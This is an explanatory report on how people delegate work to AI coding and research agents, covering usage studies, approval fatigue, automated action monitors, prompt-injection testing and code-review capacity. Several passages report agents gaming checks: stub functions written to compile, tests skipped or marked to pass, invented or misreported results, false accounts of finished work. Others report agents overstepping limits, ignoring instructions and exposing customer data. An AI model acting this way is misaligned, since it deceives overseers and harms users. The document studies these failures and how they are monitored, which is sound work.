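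It is less clear that coordination has improved. In CooperBench, the best models lost the most by working in pairs, because they had improved much more at working alone than at working together. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025. Their successors may have narrowed the gap, but two of them, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, still lost accuracy when they delegated in MS-Eval.

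Unnecessary delegation has persisted too. A year after Anthropic described its prompt rules against needlessly large teams, GPT-5.6-Sol started subagents on 72 of the 77 tasks that one agent could have handled efficiently.

In the debates, changing the model made no significant difference to how often agents agreed too early, clung to a wrong interpretation or ignored corrections. This fits Cemri and colleagues' view that better models alone won't remove these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if all its members are capable. The changes that helped gave the agents something to check their work against, such as documents they could look up or the task's original objective.

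## What usage records show about skill and supervision

Studies of execution records mostly use benchmark runs, in which nobody supervises the agents. To see how people direct agents in ordinary work, researchers use *usage records*, the logs that a company keeps of its customers' sessions. Anthropic has published several such studies, mainly of sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code. For privacy reasons, its researchers can't read customers' sessions, so Claude reads and labels the transcripts, and the researchers analyse the labels.

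The records stop when a session ends, so Anthropic can tell that Claude wrote a program and that its tests passed, but not whether anyone used it afterward.

### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. In each session, a person gave an instruction, Claude worked on it, and the person replied, typically for about four rounds. Just over half the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code. The rest were for running software, planning changes, exploring existing systems, analysing data or writing documents.

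The study mostly covers people directing Claude step by step. Testing code and orchestrating other agents together made up 5% of sessions. Anthropic also left out sessions that run without a person, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. The results may therefore not hold for a large workflow that runs overnight.

Anthropic had a model list every meaningful decision in a session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. The model also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

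The number of actions Claude took per instruction depended on this division of decisions. Claude took about 8 actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. These percentages appear to weight all decisions equally, so a user who made 70% of the planning decisions may still have left the most important one to Claude.

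### How a model rates expertise and success

The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert when asking for a Python script if they specify exactly which accounting rules it must enforce and notice that it mishandles a month-end case. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

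To measure success, Anthropic had a model judge whether the user had fully or partly achieved their goal. A session counts as a *verified success* if the model judged it fully successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history or explicit confirmation from the user. The analysis excludes the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

The table shows how outcomes varied with expertise. Anthropic compared sessions that had the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and accounted for whether the user worked in software. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. A session was "abandoned" if it failed without Claude writing any code.

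| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. People with a working knowledge of the subject do nearly as well as experts, while novices are much more likely to give up when something goes wrong.

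Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice instruction led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and a typical expert instruction to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work and the users. After adjustment for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale brought about 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 40% more actions and 60% more output.

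The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, which creates a problem that these adjustments can't fix. If Claude misunderstands a clear request and the conversation becomes confused, the user may look less expert than they are. Asking Claude to verify its work counts as a sign of expertise, and it also makes the transcript more likely to include a passing test, which a success needs to count as verified. Some of the rise from 15% to about 30% may therefore come from experts leaving better evidence. The figures for partial success don't require hard evidence, so they are probably a safer guide, and they show a smaller but still clear gap.

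### Whether people without coding experience succeed

Claude could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents they mentioned. It had instructions not to treat coding itself as a sign that someone worked in software.

In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic suggests that skill at managing people may carry over to directing an agent, but that managers may also be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

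So people whose jobs are outside software can get working code from an agent, at least as far as can be judged within a session. But the success rates don't appear to be adjusted for task difficulty, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in a folder of contracts may be much easier than an engineer's change to a payment system. The people in the sample had also chosen to use a programming tool, and some of those in other professions may have already known how to code. And a user who can't read code may confirm that a program works without noticing a security hole that an engineer would have caught.

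Anthropic concludes that agents make a coding background less important and give an advantage to people who know the problem well. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, since the occupations had similar results. The second claim is harder to establish because experts would also do better than novices without an agent. The study has no sessions without Claude for comparison, so it can't show whether the agent widened or narrowed that gap. It does show that knowledge of the subject still makes a difference when an agent does most of the execution.

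The missing comparison matters even more for capability multiplication. An accountant who gets a working script may have gained a new ability, or may have saved an hour on a job they could have done in a spreadsheet. Anthropic estimates that the average session's work became 27% more valuable over the seven months, based on what that work would cost on a freelance marketplace. It treats these prices as coarse estimates for comparing tasks, and they are based on the type of work, regardless of whether anyone accepted the result.

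The mix of work changed too. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. Better models may have left fewer bugs to fix, but new users with different jobs could also have changed the mix.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures the length of Claude Code's *turns*, the stretches of work that end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

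The longest turns therefore provide a lot of evidence about a small group of ambitious users and very little about typical use. Their length rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool and given it bigger jobs. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The doubling of Claude Code's user base between January and mid-February may have contributed, as may people's return from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

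The length of a turn is also an unreliable measure of how much work a person delegates. A job that takes one agent 40 minutes might take a team of subagents 15, so the turn is shorter even though the person delegated the same amount of work. Faster models have the same effect.

### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

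Experienced users can approve fewer actions individually and still interrupt more often, because approving and interrupting are different ways of supervising. A new user who sees every action before it happens can object at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt. A user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to change anything before the turn ends. On this reading, people move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, one would expect fewer interruptions.

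A higher interruption rate is only a rough sign of closer supervision, because users interrupt Claude for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests closer supervision. But 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never wanted. People with hundreds of sessions are also an unusual group. The data covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the users who approve everything are the same ones who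 interrupt, so some may be watching closely while others have stopped looking.

Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran without an interruption. Claude also initiates some supervision by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Claude's most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35%). These questions help only when Claude detects its own uncertainty, so they don't catch its confident mistakes.

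The study also found that, in software other companies have built on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the jobs that are hardest to check tend to get less step-by-step supervision.

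### Approval fatigue

People develop *approval fatigue* when they see so many permission requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans come up less often and concern decisions that people tend to keep for themselves, whereas a permission request may concern a technical command in the middle of a job. Many users avoid permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

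To find out whether people were reading the permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

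The decline over a session is good evidence of fatigue. The overall rate is a less certain estimate of what happens at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Someone whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully, although they would see far more requests in a normal week.

### Automated review compared with manual review

Anthropic's alternative is *auto mode*, in which a model reviews Claude's actions before they happen. Claude can read files and edit those within the project folder without review. For most other actions, a fast check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check reviews whatever was flagged. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back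 to asking the user.

The reviewer also checks handoffs between agents. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task that the user never asked for would look authorised. Auto mode reviews the task when the orchestrator assigns it, and reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back. The second review may add a warning to the results but doesn't withhold them.

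Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught 6 that auto mode allowed. Its performance didn't decline over long sessions. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous actions through.

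Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than the mistakes agents make in practice. In an earlier Anthropic test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A request to clean up code, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

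Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. The experiment supports the narrower claim that automated review catches more than people who have stopped reading.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

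This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work. The comparison also covers only sessions that safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged auto-mode sessions more readily for minor problems, a smaller share of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm even if auto mode prevented none. Counting harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode would avoid this problem, but Anthropic doesn't give that figure.

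Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 such attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Most of the protection in that test evidently came from the models, so auto mode could add little.

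In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Many people who start a team of agents will therefore see few permission requests unless they change the setting.

### The 25% rise in code submissions

Anthropic also reports that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before accepting. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, so the figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase.

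People who turn on auto mode may already have been more productive. In the autonomy study, experienced users were about twice as likely as new ones to let Claude act without approval, so a group of auto-mode users would contain more experienced people, who might submit more code in any mode. Busy teams may also have more reason to avoid interruptions for approval. If Anthropic instead compared the same people before and after they switched, newer models or a change in their projects could explain some of the rise.

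A better test would assign auto mode to some teams at random. Auto mode could plausibly save time, because Claude no longer has to wait for someone to click a button. But even if the test showed that auto mode increased pull requests, teams might not have finished more work, since people can split the same work into smaller pull requests or reject more of them.

### How much of its own research Claude leads

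In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index rates tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, which is level AL4, Claude must be able to complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

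Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. The company was therefore rating its own work, and the records may not include every correction a person made.

The rise also depends on where the line falls between AL3 and AL4. If much of the work was already close to AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of it across the line in six months. The index measures who does the work, so it can't show whether the work got better or faster.

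METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to assess the speed of that research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous work, which fits an index that places most of the work at AL3. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

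Anthropic also released figures on how it supervises these agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor reviewed every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 blocks over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person. The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor misses many dangerous actions, and 50 transcripts a week is a small sample for telling which.

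## Measured output and documented projects

Anthropic's figures on pull requests and on research led by Claude come from the company that sells the tool, and they cover the work only up to its completion. Two independent studies from 2026 cover more. One examines a single firm in detail, including its code reviews, and the other tracks the work of more than 100,000 developers through to the software they released.

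### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

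The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of that increase, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

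The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Productive developers accumulate more AI-written code because they write more of everything, which would make heavy use look more effective than it is. In the simplest model, adopting AI raised output by 42% on average. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave averages of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

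The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is decent evidence that developers weren't meeting the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, though. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because the company was unusually well suited to AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new codebases. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The upper bound is a judgement about how other companies would fare under ordinary conditions, so better tools could still produce larger gains. The gain was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per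 developer rose about 1.7 times.

### What happened to code review

The company's total pull requests grew faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
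| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. If the "before" figures hold for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. People still reviewed more pull requests than before, but the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment, so it is unclear whether anyone read the code closely. Anthropic's testers had similarly approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

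The revert rate, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers who notice a problem may fix it with a new pull request instead of reverting the change, and bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The records don't show whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring. Neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain later.

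The merge rate has a similar weakness. If reviewers become more lenient, or software approves changes automatically, a high merge rate no longer means that the code met the old standard. The decline from 91% to 85% also means that the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%.

Human review is declining elsewhere too, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, mainly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40%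 in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference. In another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

### When production doubles and review capacity doesn't

Suppose a team produces 100 changes a month and its reviewers have 100 hours to check them. One change in ten has a serious defect. Reviewers catch 70% of these defects when they spend an hour on each change and 40% when they spend half an hour. At an hour per change, they catch seven of the ten defects, which the team fixes, and the other three reach users each month.

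Agents now double production to 200 changes, with the same share of defects, but the reviewers still have 100 hours. The table shows three ways the team could respond. In the last, people review some of the changes, and an automated reviewer that catches half of all defects checks the rest.

| Response | Changes shipped per month | Defects shipped per month | Changes waiting after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
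| Before agents | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Keep spending an hour on each change | 100 | 3 | 600 |
| Spend half an hour on each change | 200 | 12 | 0 |
| People review half, software reviews half | 200 | 8 | 0 |

The first response preserves quality but does not increase the amount of finished work. The second doubles the number of changes and quadruples the number of defects. The third is better, but defects still rise from three a month to eight. To keep them at three, the automated reviewer would have to catch every defect.

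The third response would barely change the revert rate. The eight defects are 4% of the changes shipped, up from 3% before. If the team reverts a third of its defects, the revert rate rises only from 1% to 1.3%, even though nearly three times as many defects reach users.

In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes agents that made 5,001 commits, or saved sets of changes, in two weeks across the products of a company where he is the only employee. One product had 662 pull requests merged in five days. Groth, who calls himself the bottleneck, would have had less than four minutes to read each one if he worked eight hours a day, so he has other agents review the code.

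### From written code to software that people use

After a change is merged, more work remains before it becomes part of a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) links records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers to their public activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It uses a matched event study, which pairs people who start using a tool with similar people who haven't and compares how their activity changes around the starting date. Matching can't rule out that some people adopted a tool because they were about to begin a busy project.

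Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with a developer brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. The two release figures differ, but both are far below the increases in code.

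Counting releases probably understates the gain somewhat. A team that publishes an update every month will still publish twelve a year if each one contains twice as many improvements. But a fixed release schedule doesn't explain why pull requests rose so much less than lines of code.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, meaning human work that agents don't speed up. People still have to choose what to build, review the code, fit it into the existing system and decide when it is ready for release. The researchers estimate that AI and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

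A standard production formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. With equal weight on AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling only the AI effort raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited AI effort can't raise it above 1.26. Doubling both raises it to 2. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, and different weights would change the 1.26 limit. The elasticity is an estimate for the period studied and could rise if agents became able to do more of the reviewing and deciding.

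Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise. This is weaker evidence about quality. People have limited time for apps, so good new ones may take users from old ones. Some of the new software may also be for a single company or person, who could find it very valuable without adding much to total usage.

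### Half a million lines in 11 days

The best-documented large success of delegation is the port of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language while keeping its behaviour the same. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage much of the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in that work kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many such mistakes.

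In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using about 50 Claude Code workflows to port 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 agents worked at once, using an early version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

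Sumner first spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tested the translation process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

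The agents first translated everything, and none of it worked. The compiler then produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the agents. Once the program compiled, the agents turned to Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests making nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

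Sumner supervised closely, reading much of the code himself but mostly correcting the process that produced it. Within about two minutes of the start of the full run, agents were disrupting one another's uncommitted work, so he had the workflow forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the reviewers' instructions to reject long comments that justified workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

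### The defects that the tests missed

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, where something that worked in the Zig version broke in the Rust one. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from finished releases, so a feature worked in debugging versions but failed for some users. In another, an agent had left in a temporary value, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

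According to the blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, within a day of the merge somebody showed that a basic function in the new code could read memory that the program had already released. The port had copied a pattern that is safe in Zig but not in Rust.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and has a long-running dispute with Sumner, objects to the reliance on tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. The objection is partly right. Passing the tests shows that the two versions behave alike in the cases tested, and a faithful port can carry over any bug the tests had missed. The 19 regressions show that the tests also missed some differences between the versions. But calling the code "unreviewed" overlooks both the reviewing agents and Sumner's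 own reading. Liu (2026) is more precise in objecting that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so no person has read all of it.

The results in use are good so far. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Prisma, a company that hosts software built with Bun, had a script that leaked memory until the old version crashed, and found that it ran steadily on the new one. The first stable release came on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). The next update, Bun v1.4.1, fixed another 202 issues, which could include old faults as well as new ones.

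The 11 days therefore cover the work up to a passing test suite. The stable release came 14 weeks after that. In between, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review by early July and added continuous tests with random inputs. The total is still far shorter than Sumner's estimate for doing the port by hand, but a manager planning a similar project should budget for both periods.

### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

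In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power and the ability to start subagents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

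The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The orchestrators also caught five cases in which subagents had invented or misreported results. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of evidence. The agents had relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and one reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre". In the other paper, the agents tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method could work. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". The reviewers also found little original contribution and had trouble working out what the agents had done.

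Poor judgement during the work led to these faults. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but abandoned them after small tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewing agents were still rejecting the papers.

The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known sceptics of rapid AI self-improvement. Still, the faults were basic, and a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, had most of the same problems.

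### Whether verification explains the difference

An obvious explanation is that Bun had an easy and reliable check while the research papers didn't. Running Bun's tests takes only machine time, and each test either passes or fails. Judging the papers took experts who had spent months on the same questions. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* likewise lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating the port, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens.

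The research projects offer some support. The same agents, with the same budget, succeeded at the engineering, where mistakes usually make a program fail visibly, but failed at choosing evidence and drawing conclusions, where mistakes are harder to notice. This comparison is more informative than the one between Bun and the papers because the model and the project are the same. It isn't conclusive, because models may have had more training on engineering.

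The agents could have their drafts checked by a reviewing subagent and by outside AI review tools. The subagent never accepted a paper, even after as many as fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A failing test in Bun pointed to a file and an error that an agent could repair, but when a reviewer's list of mostly smaller complaints included a dataset that was too narrow, fixing that problem required a new experiment or a fresh start. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how reliable the subagent was, because both papers were poor and it might have rejected good ones too.

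The Bun port had other advantages. The Zig code specified almost everything the Rust code should do, so the agents never had to decide what was worth building. Sumner corrected the process whenever it went wrong, whereas Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave no advice on the research questions. The port also used a different model and cost far more. Neither project isolated the effect of verification, for example by repeating the port without the test suite or having an expert assess the research halfway through.

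Easy verification therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation, but the checks need to measure the right thing. The empty functions in Bun compiled but did nothing. Catching what the compiler couldn't took reviewing agents, a large test suite and an engineer reading the output.

### Why published successes are a selected sample

Sumner began the port as a week-long trial that he didn't expect to work. Had it failed, he could have deleted the code and gone on fixing bugs, and there might have been no detailed account of it. Other people have presumably tried ambitious ports, failed, and not written about them. The Bun project therefore shows that such a port is possible under good conditions, but not how often one succeeds.

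Kirgis and colleagues raise the same problem with AI-written research. A developer can generate many papers for little money, submit them all, and announce only the ones that conferences accept. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun.

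A report is fairer if it gives the number of attempts. The developers of the AI Scientist-v2 system disclosed that they submitted three papers to a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues committed to two questions before they knew the results and published both failures. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they weren't selected according to how well the agents did. The study by He and colleagues likewise followed developers who gained little as well as those who gained a lot, although all of them worked for a company that was unusually keen on AI.

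## What workers and users report

Neither published successes nor complaints are a random sample. Someone who has spent an evening repairing an agent's mistakes is more likely to write about it online than someone whose agent did the job. But complaints contain information that benchmarks and code records leave out, because the person who assigned the work knows what they wanted and how much trouble the result caused.

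In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Microsoft collected 163,487 posts about AI agents and language models from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They were looking for *delegation failures*, in which an agent handles a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. For example, they would count an agent that turns off a failing test and claims success, but not one that tries to fix a bug and can't.

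The researchers first picked out 120 posts that described such failures and sorted the failures into types. A language model then searched samples of the other posts for anything they had missed. After reviewing its suggestions, they had 23 types in seven groups. Across the whole collection, the model identified 6,623 delegation failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of failures | Example from a post |
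|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Adherence | 26.8% | An agent got approval for a plan and then did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent reported finishing an update to 15 files but had missed one |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | An agent that was only supposed to give advice started rewriting the document |
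| Social norms | 6.8% | An agent gave wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | An agent told to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped |

The most common single type of failure, at 15.4% of the total, was an agent that kept running without making progress. The next most common were ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work (11.5%) and giving a false account of what it had done (10.3%). Some of these also appear in lists of failures that researchers have compiled from execution records.

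Only 42 failures, or 0.6%, involved unnecessary subagents or subagents with too much authority, but unnecessary subagents may not be rare. Ding and colleagues found that some models start subagents on most of the tasks that one agent could handle efficiently. A user who notices only the bill would probably complain about the cost rather than the subagents, and excessive use of resources accounted for another 9.1% of failures.

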